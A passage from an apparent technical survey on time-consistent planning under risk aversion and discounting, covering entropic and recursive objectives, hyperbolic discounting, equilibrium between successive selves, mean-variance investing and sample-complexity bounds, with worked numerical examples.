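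The plan is time-consistent as long as later selves keep the original utility function, which means using a risk aversion of 0.081 at step 2. A self that resets its risk aversion to 0.1 takes the sure 4 at step 2 and plans to start gambling two steps later. If every self does this, the agent never gambles, like the earlier agent that always intends to collect its reward at the next step. Judged from the start, the agent's loss is 3.85.

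The coefficient a is measured per unit of reward, so converting it from date-0 units to date-t units multiplies it by b^t. The resetting self therefore changes its attitude to risk by keeping a at 0.1.

Whether it makes sense to care less about later risks depends on where the discount factor b comes from. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) contrasts finance, where the discount factor gives the present value of a future payment, with reinforcement learning, where researchers often tune it to make training more stable. If b reflects an interest rate, a gamble on 10 at step 10 is equivalent to a gamble on 3.49 today, and the agent has good reason to mind it less. If b is only a training aid, the agent's tolerance of distant risks is a side effect. That tolerance can become extreme. Given a large enough prize, the most the agent would risk on a coin flip rises from 6.93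 at step 0 to 19.9 at step 10 and about 1,345 at step 50.

### When the plan becomes stationary

In the example, the rule stops changing at step 2. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) proved in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that every problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal plan that follows a fixed rule from some date onwards, whatever a and b are. Jaquette had stated this result in 1973, but they found his proof hard to reconstruct and showed that one of its inequalities is false as stated.

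Their own proof has three main steps.

1. There are only finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise. The difference between the scores of any two is a very smooth function of a, so it cannot keep changing sign as a approaches zero. The ranking of these policies is therefore fixed whenever a is small enough.
2. Take the policy that ranks first for small a, and suppose that changing only its first action would improve it. Risk aversion is even smaller at the next step, so the same change would help there too, and at every step after that. Making the change permanently would give a better stationary policy, which is a contradiction.
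3. The effective risk aversion ab^t eventually becomes small enough for this argument to apply, and the planner can use the same policy from then on.

The proof relies on taking the smallest of finitely many positive limits on *a*. With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest one, and Bäuerle and colleagues cite a counterexample from 1998.

The eventual rule maximises the expected return, as a risk-neutral rule would, and risk aversion only breaks ties. Among tied policies, the rule picks the one with the smallest second moment, then, if some still tie, the one with the largest third moment, and so on.

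Bäuerle and colleagues give an example in which a player enters a lottery with a prize of 7 at every second step. The player can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, enter free with a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and enter with a 20 per cent chance. With a = 1 and b = 0.95, the best plan is to take the payment in the first four lotteries and pay for the 80 per cent chance in all later ones. This plan is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy.

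The early phase lasts longer when b is closer to 1. In the choice between 4 and the gamble, raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent take the sure 4 for 20 steps instead of 2, and the switch moves off to infinity as b approaches 1. *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2024) proves that, when the process mixes well enough, the rule for any fixed step becomes optimal for the long-run average problem once b is close enough to 1. In the example this rule is to take the sure 4, which is the best choice without discounting when a = 0.1. The eventual rule is still to gamble, however close b is to 1. When discounting is used to approximate the long-run problem, the policy therefore has to come from the early steps of the discounted plan.

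The switching date can also be sensitive to the details of the problem. Bäuerle and colleagues constructed a single choice between two lotteries whose expected discounted values are equal when b is exactly 1/2. At that value, one action is best for every a from 0 to about 3.49. If b is slightly different, that action is no longer best at a = 0, and a single action stays best only over a tiny range of a near zero.

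A planner can settle for an approximate answer by fixing a date after which the rule no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues give algorithms that do this, with stopping conditions that guarantee any required accuracy. The number of steps before the fixed rule grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. (They describe positive values of their risk parameter as risk-seeking. But they minimise the expected exponential of a cost, which is risk-averse when the parameter is positive.)

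Moghimi and colleagues bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral plan at date T. If single rewards vary by at most R, and D is the sum of the discount weights from date T onwards, the loss is at most

aR²D²/8.

This is because the entropic certainty equivalent of a bounded gamble is below its mean by at most a/8 times the square of the gamble's range. In the running example, the bound is 125 × 0.81^T, which falls below 0.01 after 45 steps. The actual loss is zero from step 2, so the bound can be very loose.

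Moghimi and colleagues proved that the drift towards risk neutrality occurs for any smooth, strictly increasing utility function, not just exponential utility, when rewards are bounded. This is because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. Conditional value at risk is an exception. Once the agent has collected enough to be sure of reaching its target, further reward doesn't affect the criterion, so the agent becomes indifferent instead of risk-neutral.

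### Applying the certainty equivalent at every step

A planner who wants the same attitude to risk at every date can build that requirement into the objective. The *recursive objective* takes an entropic certainty equivalent at each step with the same a:

V(s) = max over d of { r + b · C(V(s′); a) }.

The only difference from the previous recursion is that a replaces ab on the right. The equation no longer depends on the date, so a stationary policy is optimal. The policy is also time-consistent, because later selves use the same equation and a higher value at any next state can only raise the current value. Without discounting, b is 1 and the two recursions are identical.

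In the running example, the recursive agent and the agent that keeps resetting its risk aversion both always take the sure 4, but only the recursive agent planned to do so from the start.

The drawback is that the recursive value generally depends on more than the distribution of the discounted return. Suppose the agent receives either 10 or 0 at date 2, depending on a coin toss, and has no choices to make in the meantime. Discounted to date 0, the payment is 8.1 or 0. With a = 0.1, its value under the static objective is 3.25, regardless of when the agent learns the result of the toss.

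The recursive value depends on when the agent learns the result.

- If the agent learns it at date 1, the prospect at that date is worth either 9 or 0. The certainty equivalent is 3.52, and discounting it once gives 3.17.
- If the agent learns it only at date 2, the certainty equivalent of 10 or 0 is 3.80, and discounting it twice gives 3.08.

The agent would therefore give up a little reward to hear the news earlier, even though it could not act on it. The static objective applies all the discounting before taking the certainty equivalent, whereas in the recursive objective the amount of discounting applied first depends on when the news arrives.

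Economists have studied such preferences since the late 1970s, when David Kreps and Evan Porteus described the general family. In a *Kreps–Porteus* preference, V(s) is some increasing function of the present reward and a certainty equivalent of V(s′). The certainty equivalent can come from any increasing utility function, as long as the recursion has a well-defined solution. It always has one over a finite horizon, and shift additivity is enough to guarantee one over an infinite horizon. Under shift additivity, an error of e in the values of the next states changes the present value by at most b × e, so applying the recursion repeatedly converges to a single solution.

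The best-known members of this family are *Epstein–Zin* preferences, named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. If c is present consumption and V′ is the value at the next date,

V = [ (1 − b)c^q + b · C^q ]^(1/q), where C = (E[V′^p])^(1/p).

The parameter p sets the aversion to risk, and q sets the willingness to move consumption from one date to another. When p = q, the formula reduces to the expected discounted sum of a power utility of consumption, and a single number sets both. When p is below q, the consumer prefers to learn about risks early. Multiplying all consumption by a constant multiplies V by the same constant, so someone whose opportunities grow in proportion to wealth can ignore wealth, as Merton's investor can.

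Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, treat the choice between static and recursive objectives as a modelling question. A static objective may let an agent enter a dangerous state if the risk over the whole trajectory remains acceptable. A recursive objective discourages the agent at every step from entering such states, which may be sensible or too cautious.

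They also argue that the static problem has no obvious optimality equation and can produce time-inconsistent policies. This criticism is too strong for exponential utility. The optimality equation exists but has the risk parameter as an extra argument, and the policy becomes inconsistent only if a later self resets that parameter.

### How much data a recursive planner needs

Recursive planning is easy when the transition probabilities are known, but learning them can require a huge amount of data. Mortensen and Talebi studied a learner with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solves the recursion as though the estimates were exact.

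Suppose there are S states and A actions, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. To estimate the optimal values to within ε with high probability, their algorithm needs at most about

SA · exp(2a/(1−b)) / (ε² a² (1−b)²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least about

SA · exp(a/(1−b)) / (ε² a²).

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same algorithm more carefully and removed the 2 from the exponent. The upper and lower bounds now differ only by a factor of (1−b)². Their upper bound for finding a good policy, rather than good value estimates, can be larger by a further factor of up to 1/(1−b)².

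In the running example, rewards go up to 10. Dividing them by 10 to fit the assumption changes a from 0.1 to 1, so a/(1−b) is 10. The exponential factor is about 485 million in the first upper bound and about 22,000 in the new one. If b were 0.99, even the lower bound would contain exp(100), and no experiment could collect that many samples. A risk-neutral learner needs about SA/(ε²(1−b)³) samples, with no exponential factor.

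The reason is that a very risk-averse planner cares about very rare events. The values of two states can differ by as much as 1/(1−b), so the worse one can weigh exp(a/(1−b)) times as much in the expectation. A transition with probability exp(−a/(1−b)) can therefore noticeably affect the certainty equivalent, and the learner needs roughly exp(a/(1−b)) samples to see it once. These are worst-case results, and a problem without rare disasters may be much easier.

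### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

So far, the planner has worried about bad luck in a process with known probabilities. A hospital choosing treatments may worry more that its probability estimates are wrong. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) asked which attitudes to this second kind of uncertainty allow dynamic programming.

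In this model, the planner has a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. For any fixed transition probabilities, each policy has an ordinary expected discounted return. This return is random only because the planner doesn't know which transition probabilities are correct. The planner evaluates it with a criterion such as the mean, the worst case or an entropic certainty equivalent. The true probabilities may be drawn once and stay fixed, or be drawn again at each step.

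Benyamine and colleagues required the values to satisfy a Bellman equation on the original states, with the same criterion at every step. They considered criteria that depend only on the distribution of the return and never prefer a lower return to a higher one. If the true probabilities stay fixed, only the worst case and the best case qualify. If the probabilities are redrawn at each step, the mean is the only other criterion that qualifies.

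The mean does not satisfy the Bellman equation in one of their examples, in which a process pays 1 at each step until it stops. It continues after each step with probability x, the discount factor is 1/2, and the planner thinks every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a known x the process is worth 1/(1 − x/2), which averages 1.386 over the possible values of x. With the average x of 1/2, the Bellman equation would require a value of 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 = 1.347.

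The two numbers differ because survival is evidence of a high x, as in the hazard-rate example, and the Bellman equation does not account for this evidence at any step. If x were redrawn at each step, survival would give no information about later draws, and the equation would give the correct value of 4/3. The worst-case value of 1, at x = 0, and the best-case value of 2, at x = 1, satisfy the equation whether x is fixed or redrawn.

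Entropic certainty equivalents fail even when the probabilities are redrawn. The value of the next state enters the equation multiplied by the discount factor and a transition probability, so the criterion must scale in proportion to the outcomes. If every outcome doubles, the score must double. Entropic certainty equivalents don't scale this way, which is also why the risk parameter of exponential utility shrinks under discounting. The criterion must also be additive over independent gambles, and the earlier example of two coins showed that averaging the worst half of outcomes is not.

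Together, these two requirements nearly rule out moderate risk aversion. They imply that any gamble X has the same score as the average of n independent copies of X. As n grows, that average converges to the expected value of X, so a criterion that is continuous in the Wasserstein distance must be the expected value. The worst and best cases also meet both requirements, but they are not continuous in this distance, because the average of any number of copies still has a tiny chance of being close to either extreme.

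Dynamic programming can optimize the entropic criteria in the undiscounted setting of Marthe and colleagues. It cannot do so under the discounting considered here, but the theorem leaves room for other approaches. Benyamine and colleagues suggest adding variables to the state, using nested criteria like the recursive objective, or improving a policy directly by gradient methods. They also leave open whether a linked collection of criteria could be optimized together. The entropic criteria with a shrinking risk parameter form such a collection when the transition probabilities are known.

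### Six attitudes, six plans

Time preference and risk aversion can also interact when discounting is not exponential. Moghimi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the corner of a grid and can only move up or right. Six targets lie along the diagonal, and reaching one ends the episode. Each target pays one of two equally likely amounts, except the fourth, which pays a fixed amount.

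| Target | Steps of delay | Possible payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 |

Three levels of risk aversion were combined with two discount functions, an exponential one with b = 0.8 and a hyperbolic one that gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t). Each combination has a different best target.

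| Risk aversion | Best target, exponential | Best target, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| a = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| a = 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

Changing from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. Hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's weight faster than exponential discounting over the first few steps and more slowly after that. Waiting from step 1 to step 3 leaves 50 per cent of the weight under hyperbolic discounting and 64 per cent under exponential discounting. Waiting from step 7 to step 11 leaves 67 per cent and 41 per cent respectively.

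The risk-neutral agent chooses between the two nearest targets, where hyperbolic discounting makes an agent less patient than exponential discounting does. The risk-averse agents have little interest in either target, because an even chance of a prize or nothing is never worth more than (ln 2)/a to them, or 0.46 when a = 1.5. They choose among the safer, more distant targets, where hyperbolic discounting makes an agent more patient. The discount function alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will wait.

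In a simulated savings problem, discounting affected the choices of strongly risk-averse investors much less than those of risk-neutral investors. An investor with 100 could pay 100 for a goal halfway through the horizon or 150 for a goal at the end that was twice as valuable. Over 30 periods, risk-neutral investors bought the early goal in 44 per cent of simulations with hyperbolic discounting and 23 per cent without discounting. Investors who cared only about their worst tenth of outcomes bought it in 84 per cent with hyperbolic discounting and 89 per cent without discounting.

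### A dispute about hyperbolic agents

To find such plans, Moghimi and colleagues add the date and the reward collected so far to the state. They fix the discount weights at the start of the episode, so the agent never changes its mind about a plan, though its choices can depend on the date. With weights of 1/(1 + t) at step t, for example, an agent offered $1 now or $1.10 at the next step takes the dollar before step 9 and waits after step 9.

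They contrast this with a method that William Fedus and colleagues proposed in 2019. Both methods use the fact that a hyperbola is an average of exponentials. The learner estimates values for several exponential discount factors at once and combines them in a weighted average. According to Moghimi and colleagues, the 2019 method uses the same weights at every step, so hyperbolic discounting starts again from the present each time the agent acts. As a result, the agent takes the dollar whenever it is offered.

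Moghimi and colleagues instead multiply the weight on each discount factor by that factor to the power t, then rescale the weights to sum to one. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule for an unknown hazard rate, and as Millner and Heal's rule for keeping a group consistent when its members have different discount rates.

They call the fixed weights "theoretically incoherent" because the resulting policy need not be optimal for any single objective set at the start. The criticism is sound if the designer wants the best plan for a whole episode, but weaker if the designer wants to imitate a person whose impatience returns every day. Such a person behaves like a naive planner, so fixed weights may be the better model.

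They also compared the methods on 50 Atari video games, using risk-neutral agents and three training runs per game. The agent with changing weights did better than the agent with fixed weights in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. But only the agent with changing weights received the current time step as an input. When both agents received it, the one with changing weights did better in 33 games, and the median improvement fell to 8 per cent. More than half of the original improvement therefore seems to come from the time-step input.

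Even the remaining advantage is hard to interpret. As an episode goes on, the changing weights favour the larger discount factors, so the agent becomes more patient, which is useful in many of these games whatever the discount function. In 36 games, the agent with changing weights also beat an agent that always acted on the largest discount factor, but the latter did not receive the time step. The reported scores are average game returns, not values of the hyperbolic objective, so we cannot tell from them which agent comes closer to maximising that objective.

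## Planning as a game between successive selves

A mean-variance investor or a hyperbolic discounter who cannot sign a binding contract has to plan around later selves who will evaluate the plan for themselves. Strotz advised choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Robert Pollak in 1968, and Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari in 1973, developed this idea. The method treats the decision-maker at each date as a separate player who controls only that date's action. An equilibrium is a plan that no single player wants to leave if the later players keep to it. According to *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system*, Reinhard Selten relied on Strotz's approach when he first defined *subgame perfect equilibrium*, the general game-theoretic version of this concept.

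### Solving the game backwards

With finitely many dates, the planner works backwards from the last self, as in ordinary dynamic programming, except that each self scores the outcome by its own criterion.

In the two-stage mean-variance example with k = 0.1, this gives the sure 4 in both branches. The first self scores that at −71, 2.36 below the −68.64 it could get by committing. The first self has nothing to decide, so foresight does not help. A naive planner who expects to gamble after receiving 0 also ends up with −71.

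Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which foresight does help. At step 1, an agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at step 2 between an immediate reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step 3. The first self weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
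|---|---|---|
| 4, then nothing | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues, intending to wait for the last reward, but its second self takes the reward of 3 at step 2, leaving the first self with a value of only 5. An agent that foresees this takes the reward of 4 immediately, for a value of 8. With a binding commitment, it could have obtained a value of 9.

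Suppose the tempting reward of 3 at step 2 were only 1. The second self would then wait, so the first self could continue and get 9. Making an option worse has changed the first self's choice, even though the first self never wanted that option. An agent that maximised a single weighted sum of rewards would not change its choice, because the sequence it wants is available in both cases. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of problems to prove that equilibrium planning is not ordinary planning with a different discount function.

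### The extended Bellman system

Björk and Murgoci derived a recursion for criteria of the form

E[F(X)] + G(E[X]),

where X is the final state, such as wealth at the last date. For mean-variance, F(x) = x − (k/2)x² and G(y) = (k/2)y².

The recursion must track the expected outcome in each branch as well as the later self's score. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example gets 104 after a lucky coin, and after an unlucky one gets either a sure 3.75 or the gamble between 10 and 0. The later self gives both options a score of 3.75. But the first self scores the whole problem at −71.75 with the sure amount and −68.64 with the gamble, because the gamble's higher mean brings the expected outcomes of the two branches closer together.

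Let f(t, x) be the expected final state if the process is in state x at date t and every self follows the plan from then on. Let V(t, x) be the score that the self at date t gives this situation.

1. By definition, the score at the next state x′ is V(t+1, x′) = E[F(X) | x′] + G(f(t+1, x′)). Rearranging gives E[F(X) | x′] = V(t+1, x′) − G(f(t+1, x′)).
2. The tower property fails for the criterion as a whole but holds for each expectation inside it. So E[F(X)] is the average of the expression in step 1, and E[X] is the average of f(t+1, x′).
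3. The self at date t chooses its action d to maximise E[F(X)] + G(E[X]), taking the later actions as given.

Together, these steps give

V(t, x) = max over d of { E[V(t+1, x′)] − E[G(f(t+1, x′))] + G(E[f(t+1, x′)]) },

f(t, x) = E[f(t+1, x′)] under the maximising d,

with V(T, x) = F(x) + G(x) and f(T, x) = x at the end. In discrete time, the planner can compute both functions in a single backward pass.

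The two terms with G correct for the disagreement between selves. They cancel if G is a straight line, which leaves the ordinary Bellman recursion. For the mean-variance objective, they sum to −(k/2) times the variance of f(t+1, x′). In the two-stage example, the expected outcomes are 104 and 4, so their variance is 2,500 and the correction is −125. The later scores average 54, so the first self's score is 54 − 125 = −71.

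Some criteria require more than one extra function. The investor whose reference point is current wealth must evaluate the later selves' behaviour from today's reference point, which those selves no longer use. Björk and colleagues therefore work with a family of functions, one for each possible reference point. With delay-based discounting, they need one for each evaluation date.

They also prove that multiplying each self's criterion by a factor that depends only on its current state leaves the equilibrium plan unchanged, as expected if the factor is positive. If the selves' criteria differ only by such factors, as with exponential discounting, the selves agree and the game reduces to ordinary planning.

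### Equilibrium in continuous time

If the planner can act at every instant, a self who controls only one instant has no effect on the outcome. Björk and colleagues follow earlier work by Ekeland and others in giving each self a short interval of length h. Let J(plan) be the score at date t and state x if everyone follows the plan. Let J(deviation) be the score if the current self does something else until t + h and the later selves then return to the plan. The plan is an equilibrium if, for every t, x and deviation,

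lim inf as h → 0 of [ J(plan) − J(deviation) ] / h ≥ 0.

Dividing by h is necessary because, for almost any plan, the difference a deviation makes tends to zero as the interval shrinks.

This condition is slightly weaker than the one in discrete time. A plan can satisfy it even if some self could gain an amount proportional to h² by deviating. Björk and colleagues acknowledge that when the limit is zero, the plan may be a stationary point rather than a maximum.

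For a diffusion with drift μ and volatility σ, the recursion becomes

0 = V_t + max over d of { μV_x + ½σ²V_xx − ½σ²G″(f)f_x² },

0 = f_t + μf_x + ½σ²f_xx under the maximising d.

The last term in the first equation corrects for disagreement between successive selves. Over a short interval Δ, the expected outcome f changes by a random amount with variance σ²f_x²Δ, and G″ measures how strongly the criterion responds to this variance. For the mean-variance criterion, G″ is k.

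These equations are harder to solve than the discrete ones because each function depends on the others. Finding the best action requires f, but f depends on that action. Björk and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth solution gives an equilibrium. *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* proved the converse, that any sufficiently smooth equilibrium solves the equations.

### An equivalent consistent problem

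Finding an equilibrium determines f, so the correction term becomes a known penalty for taking action d in state x. The equation for V is then the ordinary one for a planner who incurs that penalty as it arises. Björk and colleagues conclude that for every inconsistent problem of this kind that has an equilibrium, there is a time-consistent problem with the same optimal plan and value.

In the two-stage example, the equivalent planner maximises expected return minus two penalties. One is k/2 times the variance at the second stage, which the planner can avoid by taking the sure 4. The other is a fixed penalty of 125 for the coin. Gambling after a 0 would narrow the gap between the branches, but it would not reduce the penalty for the coin, which is calculated from the equilibrium values of f, so the planner has no reason to gamble.

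The theorem helps little in finding an equilibrium, because writing down the equivalent problem requires already knowing the equilibrium. But it implies that someone who sees only the plan cannot tell whether it comes from a consistent planner with unusual running costs or from a series of selves who disagree. This doesn't conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's result, because running costs can depend on the state and action in ways that a list of discount weights cannot.

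### The mean-variance investor

Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri solved the equilibrium problem for mean-variance investors in 2010, and Björk and colleagues derived the simplest case from the general equations. This example uses the same ten-year investor as before, with k = 0.01 and a risky asset that returns 5 per cent a year with 20 per cent volatility. The gain so far is x, and the amount in the risky asset is d.

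Since the prices behave in the same way whatever the investor's wealth, it is natural to try V = x + B(t) and f = x + b(t). Then V_x and f_x are both 1, V_xx is zero, and each self maximises

0.05d − (k/2)(0.04)d².

The best amount is 1.25/k = 125, at every date and every level of wealth. The expected gain grows by 6.25 a year, half of which the variance penalty cancels, so the plan scores 31.25 over ten years. If cash earned interest at the rate i, the investor would hold 125 · exp(−i(T − t)), which is less at early dates because interest magnifies early gains and losses. (The published derivation has two wrong signs, one in the split of the criterion and one in the equation for b, but its final formulas are correct.)

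An investor with exponential utility and a = 0.01 also holds 125 throughout. In the continuous-time equations, exponential utility leads to a penalty of (a/2)σ²V_x², where σ is the volatility of wealth, and the mean-variance game leads to a penalty of (k/2)σ²f_x². V and f respond to wealth in the same way here, so the two equations are identical when a = k. Each mean-variance self controls the portfolio only for a moment and cannot make later selves offset today's result, so it weighs the mean and variance of the next moment's gain, as an exponential investor does with very small gambles.

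The two investors can differ when risks come in larger pieces. In the two-stage example, the mean-variance self is indifferent between the sure 4 and the gamble at k = 0.08, while the agent with exponential utility is indifferent at about a = 0.082. If both parameters are 0.081, the mean-variance self takes the sure 4 and the agent with exponential utility gambles. Jumps in the asset price have a similar effect, because exponential utility depends on the whole distribution of a jump, not just its mean and variance.

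The next table uses the mean-variance criterion at the start to compare the equilibrium with the other two ways of planning. The naive investor re-optimises continuously and holds 125 · exp(0.0625(T − t)).

| Investor | Initial holding | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 233.5 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 43.4 |
| Equilibrium | 125 | 62.5 | 79.1 | 31.3 |
| Naive | 233.5 | 86.8 | 111.6 | 24.6 |

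The naive investor starts with the same large holding as the precommitted one. That holding makes sense only if the investor later takes less risk after gains and more after losses, which the naive investor never does. The naive investor therefore has the same expected gain as the precommitted one, but with much more variance. The equilibrium investor knows that this adjustment will not happen and takes less risk from the start. The equilibrium investor does 6.7 points better than the naive one, and the precommitted investor does 12.2 points better still.

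### Does foresight make people save more?

Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, tested the common expectation that people who know about their own impatience save more than people who don't. In their model, a consumer spreads a fixed stock of wealth over a finite number of periods. The discount weights can be any positive numbers and can change with age. A sophisticated consumer foresees what later selves will do, while a naive one does not. Utility in each period is c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), or power utility with θ = 1 − p. A larger θ means the consumer cares more about keeping consumption even over time.

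They proved that the sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1 and a smaller share if θ is below 1, provided the selves disagree and at least three periods remain. Pollak had shown in 1968 that the shares are equal at θ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. The discount weights affect the size of the difference but not its direction, whether the consumer is biased towards the present or the future.

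The proof by Groneck and colleagues uses Jensen's inequality, but factorisation gives a shorter one. In this model, each later self consumes a fixed share of whatever wealth it receives. To the current self, leaving an amount w is therefore worth

Q · w^(1−θ)/(1−θ),

where Q is positive and depends on how the later selves will divide the money but not on w. A larger Q makes saving more attractive. The naive consumer calculates Q from the division that looks best today. The sophisticated consumer uses the division that the later selves will actually choose, which is worse by today's weights. If θ is below 1, the whole expression is positive, so a worse division means a smaller Q and less saving. If θ is above 1, the expression is negative, so a worse division means a larger Q and more saving. Under logarithmic utility, a bad division only subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect how much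 to save.

Suppose a consumer has 100 to spend over three periods, and every self gives full weight to the present and half weight to each later period.

| θ | Naive consumer spends at first | Sophisticated consumer spends at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 41.1 |

The sophisticated consumer knows that the next self will spend most of what is left. At θ = 0.5, the consumer therefore sees less point in saving. At θ = 2, the consumer worries that too little will remain for the last period, and so saves slightly more.

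Björk and colleagues solve the continuous-time problem for an investor with logarithmic utility and any discount function. In equilibrium, the investor spends at a rate equal to wealth divided by the total discount weight of everything still to come. A naive investor would spend at the same rate, as in discrete time.

In practice, it matters whether people's θ is above or below 1. Groneck and colleagues cite estimates from about 0.5, common in finance, to 2 or more, common in macroeconomics. In their calibrated life-cycle model with θ = 2, consumption differs between the two types by 0.8 per cent at the start of life and 1.4 per cent at the end. With θ = 0.5, the differences are much larger. If θ is below 1, teaching people about their own present bias would lead them to save less, which matters for governments that want them to save more.

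Epstein–Zin preferences separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. This separation shows that θ matters here because it measures resistance to moving consumption between dates. Risk aversion does not determine who saves more.

The result fails when future income is uncertain or the consumer cannot borrow freely. The share that a later self consumes then generally depends on how much wealth it receives, so the current self can influence that share through its saving. Only the sophisticated consumer takes this into account. With logarithmic utility and three periods, Groneck and colleagues show that the sophisticated and naive types behave differently if income is risky in the last period, which corrects a claim in an earlier paper by Salanié and Treich. If income is risky only in the middle period, the types still behave alike.

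### Several equilibria, or none

A game can have more than one equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent that cares only about the current step and the next and, if naive, waits forever for a growing reward. In an equilibrium, each self waits if the next will collect, and collects if the next will wait. Exactly two plans satisfy this, one in which the selves at odd steps collect and one in which those at even steps do. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1 under the first plan and 2/3 at step 2 under the second. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the second plan because it moves first, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't require this.

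Adding a deadline makes the equilibrium unique but does not remove the problem. The self at the deadline collects, so the self before it waits, the self before that collects, and so on back to the start. The agent therefore collects at step 1 if the deadline is at an odd step and waits if it is at an even step, however distant the deadline is.

Despite this, Lattimore and Hutter proved that every problem of their type has at least one equilibrium. They assume that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that rewards in the far future contribute almost nothing to the total. Their proof sets all rewards after some date to zero, finds an equilibrium by backward induction, and repeats this with later and later dates. The resulting plans need not converge, as the odd and even deadlines show, but some subsequence of them agrees on more and more of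 the early steps, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original problem. They still see the lack of uniqueness as a reason to give an artificial agent time-consistent discounting.

It is harder to prove that an equilibrium exists when states and actions are continuous. A later self's behaviour may jump at some state, and an earlier self may then have no best action, because actions improve as they approach a limit but the limit itself is worse. Bayraktar and Han (2023), in *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time*, rule this out by assuming that small changes in an action cause only small changes in the probability of every set of next states. With some conditions on costs, this assumption guarantees an equilibrium in which each self chooses an action without randomising, based only on the date and current state.

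Their assumption excludes some simple problems. If the next state is the action multiplied by a normally distributed shock, an action of zero leaves the state at zero, while any other action, however small, moves it away from zero with certainty. Investing has this feature, because someone who holds none of the risky asset faces no risk. Bayraktar and Han therefore treat the mean-variance investor separately and prove by backward induction that an equilibrium exists in which the amount invested does not depend on wealth. Björk and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists and is unique in their general continuous-time setting.

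Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be a poor plan. The definition only rules out gains that one self can make by changing its action alone, so several selves might all do better by changing their actions together.

### How long each self is in charge

The equilibrium also depends on how finely the model divides time. Suppose the ten-year mean-variance investor consists of a few selves, each able to commit to a trading rule for its whole term.

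| Length of each term | Score at the start |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 43.4 |
| 5 years | 36.7 |
| 1 year | 32.2 |
| An instant | 31.3 |

A single ten-year term is full commitment, and shorter terms lower the score towards Basak and Chabakauri's value. With n equal terms, the score is 50n(exp(0.625/n) − 1). The investor's preferences and the market are the same in every row, so the term length is a substantive assumption about how long a decision binds.

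In this example, the score approaches a limit as the terms get shorter, and a one-year term gives a score fairly close to that limit. Some saving problems are more sensitive to the length of a period. Groneck and colleagues cite work by Laibson and Maxted on consumers who discount everything after the present period by an extra factor and keep savings as a buffer against bad luck. With long periods, such a consumer's spending can rise and fall erratically as wealth increases. These irregularities disappear when a period is shorter than about two weeks.

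### Finding an equilibrium by repeated adjustment

The usual way to solve the continuous-time equations is to guess the form of V and f, as in the investor's problem. Without a good guess, one could instead try policy iteration, in which each self repeatedly improves its action given the current plan. In a time-consistent problem, every round raises the plan's value, which is how researchers usually prove that the method converges. But in a game between selves, a change that helps one self may hurt another, so the plan may not steadily improve.

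Policy iteration can fail for the agent with the growing reward. If the initial plan has every self collect, each self prefers to wait for the larger reward at the next step, so the revised plan has every self wait. But if no other self will collect, each self prefers to collect now, so the next revision restores the original plan. The method alternates between these two plans forever and never finds either equilibrium.

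Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, avoid such sudden switches by rewarding each self for randomising. The reward is λ times the entropy of the self's choice, which measures how widely the self spreads probability over the actions. Each self's best response is then to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(v/λ), where v is the action's immediate benefit plus its effect on what follows. A small change in the estimated values therefore causes only a small change in the plan.

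They could not measure progress by the distance to a known solution, because nobody had shown that these equations had one. They proved instead that the difference between one round and the next shrinks fast enough for the plans to converge. After n rounds, the error is at most

C · (3/4)ⁿ,

where C depends on the horizon and other features of the problem but not on n. Eight more rounds therefore reduce this bound by a factor of ten. The limit is an equilibrium, and the proof also shows that the equations with the entropy reward have exactly one smooth solution. The result covers non-exponential discounting, changing reference points and nonlinear functions of an expected outcome, all of which can appear in the same problem.

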